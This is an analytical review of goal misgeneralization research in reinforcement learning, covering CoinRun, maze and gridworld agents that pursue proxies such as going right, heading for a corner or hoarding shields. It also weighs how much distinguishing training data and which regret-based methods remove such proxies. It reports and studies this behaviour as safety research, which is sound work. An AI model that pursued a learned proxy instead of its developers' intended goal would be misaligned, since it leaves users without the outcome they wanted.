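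Training can reverse an agent's preference between colour and shape. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, taught an agent in a 3D world to approach the object that a word named. One made-up word always referred to a black pencil, and they tested whether the agent would apply it to a blue pencil or a black fork. After learning equal numbers of colour and shape words, the agent favoured colour. It favoured shape only after learning 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suspect that classifiers trained on photographs prefer shape because most of their categories depend on it. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, likewise conclude that convolutional networks have no intrinsic shape bias.

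A better general rule may be that networks use whatever is easiest to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) gave a network images containing a circle and a square whose colours both helped predict the label. The network relied more on the larger object, even when that object was the less reliable guide. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found that networks rely most on shape for ordinary photographs, colour for medical images and texture for satellite and aerial images.

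This fits the maze experiments well. The agent that chose the yellow gem saw objects only a few pixels across, too small to have much of a shape. Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16 × 16 pixels, so its shape was easy to see, and one of their colours was hard to distinguish from the walls. In their estimates, crosses, rings and pluses had a stronger effect than red or blue, but diamonds had a weaker one.

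The background colour may also matter. Brown and Young's floor must have been lighter than the black walls. If it was white, red and blue crosses would both appear dark in the green channel, and a network that relied on this channel would treat them alike. On Ramanauskas and Şimşek's black background, a red line and a blue line share no channel. Nobody has tested this explanation, but training the same agents on a black floor with white walls would test it.

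### What a ranking shows about a single proxy

One score for each of the 24 objects predicts most of an agent's 276 preferences between pairs, including those between objects it had never encountered. This is good evidence that the agents don't respond to each new pair with an unrelated habit. The effects of changing colour and shape are also largely additive. One value per feature removes 66% of the random model's loss, compared with 75% for one value per object, so an agent's responses to a new colour and to a new shape are a good guide to its response when both change.

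The agents behave more like the "weighted" agent in the seven tests described earlier, which adds up several cues, than like one that follows a single proxy. Agents trained in two stages often pursue features of both goals. Predictions based only on an agent's strongest preference would be wrong whenever several weaker preferences together outweighed it.

The agents' goals could also depend on the situation in ways the scores don't show. Brown and Young pooled 100 mazes for each pair, so a 62% preference for the cross could mean that the agent chooses somewhat randomly in every maze. It could also mean that the agent always takes the cross in some mazes and always takes the diamond in others, as the maze network did with the cheese and the corner when their distances changed. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger found that agents in a simple environment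 generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often with no obvious reason for the choice. They proposed that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues. Checking whether distance predicts the choices within each pair would show whether Brown and Young's agents do something similar.

A ranking also does not prove that the network represents a goal. A network could produce a ranking just by responding more strongly to some colours and shapes and moving towards the strongest response. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization does not require an internal representation of a goal, and the distinction may not matter for predicting which object an agent will reach. It would matter if the agent had to give up a nearby object to get a better one later, which these tests never required.

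Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training sequence, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show that the random seed can change results a lot. This does not undermine the finding that each agent is fairly consistent, since that compares an agent with itself. Patterns averaged over many agents, such as the generally strong influence of shape, should also be fairly reliable. But any particular agent's ranking might change if it were retrained with another seed, and part of the gap between the model's loss of 0.151 and the 0.125 from fitting each agent separately may be due to the choice of seed. Repeating a few of the training sequences with many seeds would show how large that part is.

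All the agents also used the same network design and training algorithm, PPO. The tests varied only the objects, keeping the mazes the same size and the same kind of layout as in training. An agent that ranks 24 objects consistently under those conditions might rank them differently in a larger maze, or fail to reach any of them.

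## How much training diversity it takes to remove the proxy

The CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 levels that varied in layout but always had the coin in the same place, so more levels of the same kind would not have corrected its proxy. Only distinguishing levels, where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior, can correct it.

Researchers have added distinguishing levels either by mixing a small share of fully randomized levels into otherwise unchanged training, or by letting the coin or the cheese move within a limited region in every level. The amount of variation needed differs greatly between environments.

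### Random coins in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that differed in how many of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. They tested each agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly, and counted how often it missed the coin and ran to the end. Agents trained with random coins in 2% of levels did this about a third as often as agents trained with none, and higher percentages reduced it further. A reader called adamShimi worked out the factor of three from a graph in an earlier LessWrong post about the experiment, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021). Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that 2% prevents goal misgeneralization, which slightly overstates the result, because about a third of the failures remained.

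Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, and the agent played each of them many times. If an average episode lasted 50 to 100 steps, the 200 million training steps covered two to four million episodes, and 40,000 to 80,000 of those had a randomly placed coin.

The random coins also seem to have made the agents less capable. The same reader noticed that capability failures became more frequent, and suggested that the agent might have learned to attempt something more complicated than running right but wasn't yet competent enough to do it. According to the later paper, these failures come from each agent's training levels, where the coin was usually still at the end, so the agents had apparently become worse at ordinary levels too.

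An agent that dies before it reaches the end does not count as misgeneralizing, so this loss of skill may explain some of the improvement in the main result. However, the agents would have had to become very bad at surviving for it to explain most of the improvement.

### When the object moves only a little

Shah and colleagues placed each coin at random within a stretch at the end of the level, and varied the length of that stretch in steps of 10% of the level's length. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level collected coins anywhere, and the researchers conclude that even mild diversity is enough. In a selection of videos they published, one of these agents still dodges monsters and obstacles on its way to the coin.

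Coin positions varied in steps of 10%, so a coin in the last fifth of a level could be 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. The coin was therefore always near the end, but in about two thirds of the training levels it wasn't at the end itself. That is more than thirty times the 2% in the other experiment. These agents could also train on almost 100 million distinct levels. The result is good evidence that coins near the end can teach an agent about coins everywhere, but it doesn't show that a few such coins would be enough.

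The same approach worked much less well in the corner maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a square region at the top right and enlarged the region from 1 to 16 squares across. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer reliably got the agents the cheese.

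This is less surprising given that α always refers to a particular proxy, and new levels can penalize one proxy but not another. With a 5 × 5 region, the cheese lies in the corner itself in only a small minority of mazes, so α is close to 1 for an agent that walks to the corner and stops. Another agent might walk to the top-right region and then take whatever cheese it finds there. That agent loses almost nothing in any training maze, so α is about zero for its proxy and further training of the same kind won't correct it. The n = 5 network that Mini and colleagues studied had trained on such a region, and it behaved a little like this second agent. The farther the cheese lay from the corner, the less likely the mouse was to fetch it.

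When the coin is always in the last fifth of a CoinRun level during training, an agent could learn a similar proxy, which is to run to the last fifth and then look for the coin. The agents that Shah and colleagues trained did not learn it, probably because CoinRun's screen follows the character and shows only the part of the level around it. A coin 90% of the way along therefore looks much like a coin 30% of the way along, and a network that responds to one will probably respond to the other. The maze agent sees the whole maze at once, so it can easily distinguish the top right from the bottom left. Showing the maze agent only the squares around it would test this explanation.

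*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) tests a remedy on another series of maze agents, with regions from size 0 to size 10. A reward model, informed by a language model's feedback, penalizes biased behaviour during training. The remedy helped most at size 4. The ordinary agent learned to generalize without it when the regions were larger, and it made no difference at size 1, where the proxy and the intended goal are indistinguishable. The agents trained with the remedy earned the maximum training reward at every size, so it was impossible to tell from that reward which of them would generalize.

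Short episodes can limit diversity just as a small region can. In Monster Gridworld, another environment from Shah and colleagues, an agent gains reward for collecting apples and loses reward when a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but each one destroys a monster on contact, so they are worth collecting only while monsters remain. Some agents trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. When tested in 200-step episodes, these agents had often destroyed all the monsters after the first 25 steps, but they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes did not do this, and behaved almost exactly like agents trained in 200-step episodes.

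The behaviour of agents trained on short episodes fell between always putting shields first and pursuing the intended goal. The lack of diversity therefore seems to have shifted the balance between two preferences rather than replaced one goal with another.

### Measuring the threshold

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the most systematic measurements. They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison, in three gridworlds. Two, Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, are their versions of the earlier games. In the third, Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is on a dish at a random square in ordinary levels, and the cheese and dish are in separate places in distinguishing levels. Only the cheese earns a reward, but touching either object ends the episode.

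The results below come from ordinary training, in which a program draws new levels at random before each round of updates. In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, agents stopped misgeneralizing once about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing levels. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. Multiplying each percentage by the length of training roughly estimates how much experience the agents had with distinguishing levels. CoinRun is included for comparison.

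| Environment | Share of distinguishing levels | Total steps | Steps in distinguishing levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on a Dish | 0.1% | 200 million | 0.2 million | misgeneralizes |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1% | 200 million | 2 million | pursues the cheese |
| Cheese in the Corner | 1% | 200 million | 2 million | misgeneralizes |
| Cheese in the Corner | about 10% | 200 million | 20 million | pursues the cheese |
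| Keys and Chests | 1% | 400 million | 4 million | misgeneralizes |
| Keys and Chests | about 10% | 400 million | 40 million | pursues the chests |
| CoinRun | 2% | 200 million | about 4 million | misgeneralizes about a third as often |

As in Cheese in the Corner, the agents that missed the cheese in Cheese on a Dish scored well on reaching the proxy, so their low scores were not capability failures. A proxy score is harder to define for Keys and Chests, so the researchers measured how many keys the agent carried on average. Each level has at most three chests to open, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably collecting too many.

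Agents that trained only in distinguishing levels (10 keys and 3 chests) did badly in ordinary levels (3 keys and 10 chests), which they had never seen.

The same researchers also combined the two methods of adding variety. They placed the cheese away from the corner in only a small share of levels, and within a region of varying size around the corner. Under ordinary training, the agents did badly whatever the size of the region, even when it covered the whole maze. The share of such levels was evidently too small to correct the proxy, so this experiment can't show how much the size of the region matters.

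### What a near-perfect score permits

Abdel Sadek and colleagues introduce their experiments with a theorem about why a small α, the fraction of training levels that are distinguishing, is dangerous. In each distinguishing level, at least one way of pursuing the proxy perfectly loses more than C of the return from the intended goal, where returns range from 0 to 1. In all other levels, called non-distinguishing, every perfect way of pursuing the proxy is also perfect for the intended goal. The theorem assumes that training leaves the agent within ε of the best possible average return and that a fraction β of deployment levels are distinguishing.

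Their Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy with all of these properties:

- its average return in training is within ε of the best possible;
- it pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment;
- its average return in deployment falls short of the best possible by more than βC.

The proof builds this policy level by level. In each distinguishing level, the policy follows one of the ways of pursuing the proxy that lose more than C. In every other level, it pursues the proxy in any perfect way. Its average return in training is

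V(train) = α · V(distinguishing) + (1 − α) · V(other)

The policy pursues the proxy perfectly, which is enough to match the best policy in every level except the distinguishing ones. Returns range from 0 to 1, so it loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and at most α on average in training. Since α ≤ ε, its average training return is within ε of the best policy's. In deployment, it loses more than C in a fraction β of the levels and nothing in the rest, so it loses more than βC on average.

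When α = 0.02 and the best possible return is 1 in every level, an agent that ignores the intended goal earns a return of 1 in 98 of every 100 levels and, at worst, 0 in the other two. Its average return is at least 0.98, so it loses at most 0.02 by ignoring the goal. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best return may therefore produce this agent. If C is 0.9 and every level in deployment is distinguishing, the same agent loses more than 0.9 on average.

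Ignoring coins probably loses even less reward in CoinRun. When Armstrong and colleagues placed coins at random, even a crude policy of running right collected them in more than half of the levels. Ignoring coins therefore loses less than 0.5 reward in a typical distinguishing level, and less than 0.01 on average when 2% of levels are distinguishing. An agent that died in 1% of training levels would lose about as much. If trained CoinRun agents fall at least that far short of perfect, which seems likely, a policy that ignores coins would still count as approximately optimal. But the agents trained with 2% random coins mostly learned to fetch them.

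This does not contradict the theorem, which shows only that such a policy exists. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias. Training changes the network in whatever direction currently increases reward, rather than picking at random among the policies within ε of the best. In CoinRun, reward favours neither behaviour in ordinary levels but consistently favours fetching the coin in levels where the coin is placed at random. Even a small incentive can have a large effect if nothing opposes it and training lasts long enough. Whether it is enough depends on how much the network has to change, which the theorem does not address.

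A share above ε doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose α is 0.1 and training stops within 0.02 of the best. An agent that ignored the intended goal in every distinguishing level could lose up to 0.1, so training might rule it out. But an agent that ignored it in only one distinguishing level in five would lose at most 0.02, so training could still produce it.

Unlike Friedl and colleagues' lemma, Theorem 1 allows the two goals to disagree in some training levels, because it also allows training to fall slightly short of the optimum. Neither result shows that an agent would have the same proxy everywhere. A policy that headed for the end wall in some distinguishing levels and for the rightmost point in others could also be within ε of the optimum, since any loss is acceptable in levels that are rare enough.

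### Visibility and length of training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used Cheese on a Dish to test two explanations for the different thresholds. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking one kind of object. The researchers used one grid for the cheese but six identical grids for the dish, to encourage the agent to follow the dish. When they used only one grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Extra dish grids made the agents much more likely to misgeneralize.

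The game, rewards and mazes were the same throughout this comparison, so the threshold depends partly on how prominently the agent's input displays the proxy. The 1% figure for Cheese on a Dish is therefore partly a result of using six grids. But visibility does not explain why Cheese in the Corner needed about ten times as much training diversity. No grid in that game marks the corner as a target, while the cheese has its own grid in both games.

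The researchers also extended training in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million to 1,500 million steps. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agents still misgeneralized at 200 million steps but gradually stopped as training continued. This result comes from only three training runs, but it is evidence that distinguishing levels can remove a proxy the agent has already learned, which the CoinRun experiment could not show. It also fits the theorem, because longer training should bring the agent's return closer to the best possible and so reduce ε.

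With smaller shares, even 1,500 million steps helped little. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, but the results in this game are consistent with a simpler idea, that agents need a certain amount of experience of distinguishing levels, however thinly it is spread. At a share of 0.01%, 1,500 million steps include only 0.15 million in distinguishing levels. That is less than the 0.2 million that agents with a share of 0.1% had received by 200 million steps, when they too were still misgeneralizing.

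The amount of training diversity needed to remove the proxy differs between environments. Two million steps in distinguishing levels were enough in Cheese on a Dish but not in Cheese in the Corner. Monster Gridworld also shows that longer training can't be relied on to remove the proxy. Shah and colleagues trained those agents for at least 3 billion steps, until their performance had converged, and the agents trained on short episodes still collected too many shields. Their training included moments without monsters, but evidently these were too rare, or had too little reward at stake, to correct the behavior.

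### What the agent still has to learn

The threshold in Keys and Chests may be high because pursuing the proxy there loses little reward. A mouse that goes to the dish instead of the cheese gets no reward, but one that collects too many keys can still open the chests afterwards. Delaying every chest by 40 steps reduces the return by only about 4%, or 0.4% on average when 10% of levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always missed the cheese in 1% of levels would lose about 1%. The true loss in Keys and Chests may be higher, because episodes end after 128 steps and the mouse may run out of time to open every chest.

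The difference between the two cheese games more plausibly comes from what the mouse learns in ordinary levels than from the reward it loses by pursuing the proxy, since stopping at the corner and stopping at the dish both usually earn nothing. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and the dish lie together at a different square each time, so the mouse learns to walk to any part of the maze. To get the cheese in a distinguishing level, it only has to follow the cheese instead of the dish. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse learns only routes to the top left in ordinary levels, so it has to learn from distinguishing levels both to seek the cheese and to find its way to the rest of the maze.

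If that is correct, part of the failure in Cheese in the Corner is a lack of skill, even though the mouse reaches the corner competently. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is also capable of achieving the intended goal in the test environment, which they provisionally define as needing only a little extra training to do so. A mouse that had learned only routes to the corner might not meet that condition. One could test this explanation by adding levels without cheese, where the mouse earns a reward for reaching some other object anywhere in the maze. These levels would teach it to navigate without separating the cheese from the corner. If the explanation is right, fewer than 10% distinguishing levels should then be enough to remove the proxy.

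CoinRun fits this explanation reasonably well. Its ordinary levels already teach the agent to run, jump and avoid enemies, and fetching a coin in the middle of a level takes little more. The agent also runs into many of the randomly placed coins by accident, so training can reinforce whatever it was doing when it picked them up. A mouse heading for a corner is less likely to find cheese that lies down another passage.

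The simplicity of the proxy seems to matter less than one might expect. jbkjr and Langosco suggested that the CoinRun agent learned to go to the end because moving as far right as possible is a very simple rule, and they said the same of going to the corner in the maze. adamShimi objected that finding the corner of a maze is much more complicated than moving right, and proposed that the gap in complexity between the proxy and the intended goal might determine how many well-chosen examples an agent needs. By that measure, CoinRun should need many examples, since "move right" is far simpler than "find the coin", but as the commenter also noted, it needed very few. The number of examples needed may depend more on what the agent still has to learn to pursue the intended goal than on how simple the proxy is.

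The CoinRun and gridworld results are only loosely comparable, however, because the two groups trained their agents differently. Langosco and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher than Abdel Sadek and colleagues did, so each update could change the network more. In CoinRun they also gave ten times as much weight to a bonus for unpredictable actions as the other group did in the cheese games. Both settings might help an agent abandon a proxy sooner. The bonus can't be the whole explanation, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the higher value in Keys and Chests and still needed about 10%. Training CoinRun agents with the gridworld settings, or vice versa, would show how much of the difference between 2% and 10% comes from the games.

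## Whether the proxy is gone or only confined

Placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun training levels removed about two thirds of the goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues measured this by moving the coin in the test levels, which is the same change the agents had seen in training. The agents may have stopped pursuing "go right" altogether, or they may still have pursued it in situations that neither the training nor the test included.

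### Four readings of the 2% result

Perhaps the agent learned "go right" only because of how a tie between two goals was broken. When the coin always lies at the end, going right and getting the coin earn the same reward, so something other than reward must determine which goal the network learns. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that training usually produces the simpler goal because more networks implement it. In a network with three parameters, a goal that fixes one parameter corresponds to a surface of possible networks, while a goal that fixes two corresponds to a line, and training is more likely to reach a point on the surface. One commenter thought that the order in which a network learns things might matter more.

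In either case, the preference might vanish as soon as the rewards differ. To test this, a researcher could give the agent 10 points for getting the coin in the varied levels and 9 points for reaching the end without it. If "go right" only decided between equally rewarded options, even this one-point difference should eventually remove it.

The agent may instead have learned the intended goal, in which case it should still fetch the coin after changes that training never included, such as a level that runs from right to left. Another test is to remove the coin, but the result is hard to interpret. An agent that seeks only the coin would still run right at first, because the screen shows only part of the level and the rest lies to the right. At the end wall, an agent with a leftover preference for going right should keep pushing. But an agent that seeks only the coin might push too, because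 these networks have no memory of having searched the level. A fairer test would compare the 2% agent with one trained with randomly placed coins in every level. If the 2% agent stays at the wall more often, some of its old preference probably remains.

The same test is cleaner with a mouse in a maze because the mouse can see the whole maze. Trim and Grayston's mouse still headed towards the top right when there was no cheese, although networks in that family can also pursue cheese.

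Alternatively, the agent may pursue the coin in settings where training varied the coin's position and the proxy everywhere else. To check, a researcher could vary the coin's position during training only in levels with one kind of background, then test the agent with the coin moved in levels with other backgrounds. An agent whose proxy is confined would fetch the coin in levels with the first background and run past it in the others. The maze results on position fit this reading fairly well. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear in training, their agents did better when the cheese was placed anywhere in the maze, but kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

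Finally, the result may not be evidence about removing a proxy, because Langosco and colleagues trained a new agent for each share of random coins, and the 2% agents may never have had the proxy. The direct test is to take a finished agent that runs past coins, resume its training with random coins in 2% of levels, and measure how long its behavior takes to change. Training it again on levels with the coin at the end would then show whether "go right" comes back faster than it first formed.

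Several of these readings could be true together. The tie-breaker reading is about why the original agents went right, so it fits with the 2% agents having learned either the intended goal or a confined proxy. But it can't be the whole explanation in every game. In Monster Gridworld, as Shah and colleagues point out, agents gained reward for apples and never for shields, so their training contained the information needed to distinguish the two goals. The agents trained on short episodes still collected too many shields.

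### How much experience 2% provides

The training settings suggest that the 2% agents had many chances to learn about moved coins. Langosco and colleagues trained them for 200 million steps, the default that *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets for this family of games. At 50 to 100 steps per episode, 40,000 to 80,000 of their episodes had a randomly placed coin. Even if every episode had lasted 1,000 steps, the maximum according to Armstrong and colleagues, about 4,000 episodes would have had one.

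These episodes were also spread evenly over training. The agent played 256 copies of the game at once, and the algorithm updated the network after every 256 steps in each copy, for a total of about 3,050 rounds of updates. Each round included roughly 650 to 1,300 episodes, 13 to 26 of them with a moved coin, so nearly every update would have contained some evidence against running past coins. The about 2,000 levels with a moved coin came up 20 to 40 times each.

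A large count of distinguishing levels doesn't guarantee success. In the Cheese in the Corner game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, ordinary training draws 256 new mazes for every 32,768 steps, or about 1.56 million in a full run. When 1% of these were distinguishing levels, or about 15,600 mazes, the mouse still misgeneralized. The count makes the CoinRun result less surprising, but we can't tell from it which of the four readings is right.

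### Where the mouse still misses the cheese

A middling average score may not reveal that a proxy is confined to certain positions. A mouse that collects half of the available reward might fetch the cheese from every square half the time, or always from half of the squares and never from the others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made maps of 122 cheese positions that can help distinguish these cases. For each training method and share of distinguishing levels, they ran the final policy from the first of eight training runs for 512 steps with the cheese at each position, then coloured each square by the average return.

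The repair was often partial. As the share of distinguishing levels rose, the mouse succeeded for a larger proportion of cheese positions, but some policies still had "blind spots", positions where they failed. More advanced training methods also increased that proportion but did not remove every blind spot.

However, the blind spots look like gaps in what the mouse had learned from rare examples. They don't show a proxy surviving outside the range of training, because the distinguishing levels in these runs could have cheese anywhere in the maze. The maps also show only how well the mouse did, and a mouse that missed the cheese may have gone to the corner or got stuck on the way.

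Some blind spots may be due to chance. An episode ends after 128 steps if the mouse doesn't reach the cheese, so 512 steps allow only four failed attempts. A mouse that succeeds half the time would still fail all four about one time in 16. All 122 mazes also had the same walls and starting square, so a blind spot might depend on a particular route rather than on the position of the cheese. Repeating the maps with more attempts and several wall layouts would test both explanations.

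### Searching for the levels that remain

Ordinary training reveals leftover failures only when it happens to sample levels where they occur. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied methods that search for such levels deliberately. In these methods, a program called the adversary estimates the agent's regret in many levels and selects those with the highest estimates.

Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and the discount factor is 0.999. The best possible return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.981. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets no reward, so its regret is about 0.981. If the cheese is in the corner and the mouse takes two extra steps, its regret is only about 0.002. The adversary therefore ranks the first maze far above the second, even though it was not given the information that the mouse's proxy is the corner.

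Choosing levels with low *return* would not work as well, because return is also low in unsolvable levels. When the researchers tried this in Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the stored mazes for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes. The resulting policies did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

The simpler of the two regret-based methods is robust prioritized level replay (PLR). It stores 4,096 levels in a buffer and works as follows:

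1. In about two cycles out of three, it draws new levels from the ordinary training mix and runs the current policy in them to estimate regret. The policy doesn't learn from these runs.
2. In the remaining cycles, it draws levels from the buffer, favouring those with high regret, trains the policy on them and updates their estimates.
3. It keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret and discards the others.

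PLR can repeat a useful level, but it must first find one in the training mix. The other method, ACCEL, can also create new levels. After each training cycle, it copies the levels just used and makes 12 small random edits to each copy, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the mouse's starting square. It then estimates the policy's regret in the edited levels and stores the most useful ones. In the main experiments, the edits never changed whether the cheese was in the corner, so ACCEL could make more distinguishing levels only by editing one it already had.

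### What minimizing regret guarantees

Ordinary training looks for a policy π with a high average return on a fixed mix of levels. Regret-based training aims instead at

min over π of [ max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ]

where Λ is any mix of levels the adversary might choose, and G(π; Λ) is the policy's average regret on that mix. The inner maximum is the worst mix for a given policy, and training looks for the policy whose worst case is least bad.

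Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the deployment mix.

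Under the regret objective, an ε of 0.01 allows a loss of at most 0.01 in *any* level, because the adversary could choose a mix consisting of that level alone. Theorem 1, by contrast, allows an agent to lose everything in levels that are rare enough. The regret guarantee also doesn't depend on the agent having a single proxy. Regret measures the shortfall on the intended goal, so several proxies or a collection of local habits would also raise it if they reduced the agent's reward.

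The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The adversary must be able to choose every level that could occur in deployment. If training levels never include permeable walls or new colours, the theorem doesn't cover them.
- The reward must be correct in the rare levels as well as the common ones.
- Training must come close to the smallest worst-case regret. If the adversary finds only approximately the worst mix, the guarantee weakens by the amount it falls short.
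- The policy must see the whole level. Otherwise some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee needs an extra term. This applies to CoinRun, where most of the level is off screen.

Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem limits only how much reward the agent loses, so the agent could still pursue the proxy where doing so loses little reward. With a discount factor of 0.999, a 10-step detour through the corner reduces the cheese's value to the mouse by about 1%. A mouse that always visited the corner first could therefore meet a bound of 0.01 in mazes where the detour was that short.

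### What the adversaries achieved

In most experiments, the adversaries selected distinguishing levels much more often than they appeared in the training mix, and the policies generalized better. When distinguishing levels made up 1% of the training mix in Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded, while ordinary training still failed. When distinguishing levels were very rare in Cheese on a Dish, most of the regret-based methods did better within 200 million steps than ordinary training did in 1,500 million.

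The best results came from ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers calculated by solving each level with a graph algorithm. It was robust in all three games at every positive share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to 0.001%. At that share, a full run of Cheese in the Corner would draw only about 16 distinguishing mazes from the training mix. But ACCEL could keep the useful ones, make edited copies and train on them repeatedly, so distinguishing levels made up much more than 0.001% of the agent's training.

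Even when the share of distinguishing levels was zero, ACCEL made its own and filled its buffer with them if the edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. The policies then generalized correctly. These agents trained on distinguishing levels, so their success doesn't show that an agent can learn the intended goal without them. It shows that developers don't need to find such levels themselves if a program can create them. Developers still have to decide what the program may edit, and here the permitted edits included the feature that makes a level distinguishing.

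The methods did worse when they had to estimate the best possible return from experience. They then estimated regret as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level minus its current average return. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in some maze, both returns are zero, so the estimated regret is also zero, and the adversary may discard the maze even though the mouse fails completely in it.

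In Keys and Chests, this led ACCEL to do worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels have only 3 chests, so an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance, and the estimator understates how much the agent could improve. As a result, the adversary stopped favouring these levels. The bad estimates affected ACCEL more than PLR, apparently because ACCEL has more freedom to alter the buffer, so bad estimates can change it more. ACCEL succeeded in the same game with exact regret, so the search did not cause the failure.

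In another experiment, the cheese could move only within a region around the corner during training. Ordinary training failed for every size of region, but the regret-based methods sometimes produced a mouse that did well with cheese anywhere in the maze. If the region was small, such a success would be evidence that learning can spread beyond the part of the maze where the cheese moved in training. The largest region covered the whole maze, so success with it would not be evidence of this.

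The mazes the adversary chooses could also help show whether an agent has one proxy. A mouse with a single proxy, such as going to the corner, should fail the same way in all its high-regret mazes, while a mouse with a collection of habits should make many different mistakes. Recording where the mouse goes in each selected maze would separate these cases, which counting distinguishing levels doesn't do.

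### Moved coins without rewards

Regret-based training needs a correct reward in the new levels. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without one in CoinRun. They first trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end. The agent then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, travelling mainly right and receiving no reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each level. The ACE algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from the original training and produced two possible reward functions, which amounted to "go right" and "get the coin".

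*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) later explained how ACE works for image and text classifiers. The paper calls a misleading correlation complete when the labelled data contain no exceptions to it, as with the coin's position in the original training. More data of the same kind can't show which feature is intended. ACE therefore trains two or more classifiers that must all give the correct answer on the labelled data. It then finds the unlabelled examples on which they already disagree most, and trains them to disagree there with more confidence. It leaves the other unlabelled examples out of this step so that the classifiers don't learn to disagree about everything.

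The method requires an assumption about how often the two concepts disagree in the new data. Daniels and colleagues tested it on six datasets with three random seeds each. A version that assumed disagreement in at least 10% of cases did best when the true figure was 10%. A version that assumed at least 50% did best when the true figure was 50% or more, but it did poorly when the figure was lower.

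In CoinRun, an image of a coin in the middle of a level can distinguish between the two candidate rewards. Armstrong and colleagues showed a person one typical high-scoring image for each reward function and asked which was correct. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward. It collected the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent.

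The researchers describe the 71.70% as a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent. That figure is the ratio of the two agents' leads over the crude rightward policy, 16.20 and 3.63 percentage points. Measured by coins collected, the improvement is about a fifth. The paper reports one success rate for each agent and doesn't show how much it varies between training runs.

Armstrong and his co-author Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE, and it stood to gain from a good result. Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that the company had just raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million and had a patent pending. The algorithm was proprietary when the 2023 CoinRun paper appeared, and the paper didn't describe it in enough detail for others to repeat the experiment. Armstrong also told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many new levels.

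The additional training was only one two-thousandth as long as the original run, or roughly 1,000 to 2,000 episodes if each took 50 to 100 steps. Such a quick change suggests that the preference for going right was not deeply fixed, which favours the tie-breaker reading. But the coin was randomly placed in all of the new levels, rather than in 2% of them, and the agent still missed it in more than a quarter of the test levels. The two candidate rewards don't cover every possible proxy either. If the agent had also learned to approach the end wall or avoid turning left, a choice between "go right" and "get the coin" might not have revealed it.

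### Retraining after the proxy has formed

Unlike the 2% agents, the ACE agent had trained with the coin always at the end before it encountered a moved coin. Tree Gridworld, a game in which Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping trees, also provides evidence that training can undo a proxy. Trees grow back faster when more are left, so the best policy is to chop sparingly. The agent learned continuously across 256 copies of the game, and nothing reset the environment when the agent made a mistake.

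At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement earned more reward. It learned to chop even when only one to three trees remained, and soon cleared most of the environments of trees. A long period with almost no reward followed. The agent then stopped chopping when one to three trees remained, and the trees began to recover. Later it left them alone when there were six or fewer, and chopped readily only when there were more.

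Training had therefore undone "chop as fast as possible", but apparently in stages. For a time, the agent seems to have behaved sustainably when trees were very scarce and less so when there were a few more. A tester who checked it only in nearly bare environments would have concluded too early that the proxy was gone. Training could correct the agent only because its mistakes gave it plenty of experience with scarce trees and because some trees still grew back. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

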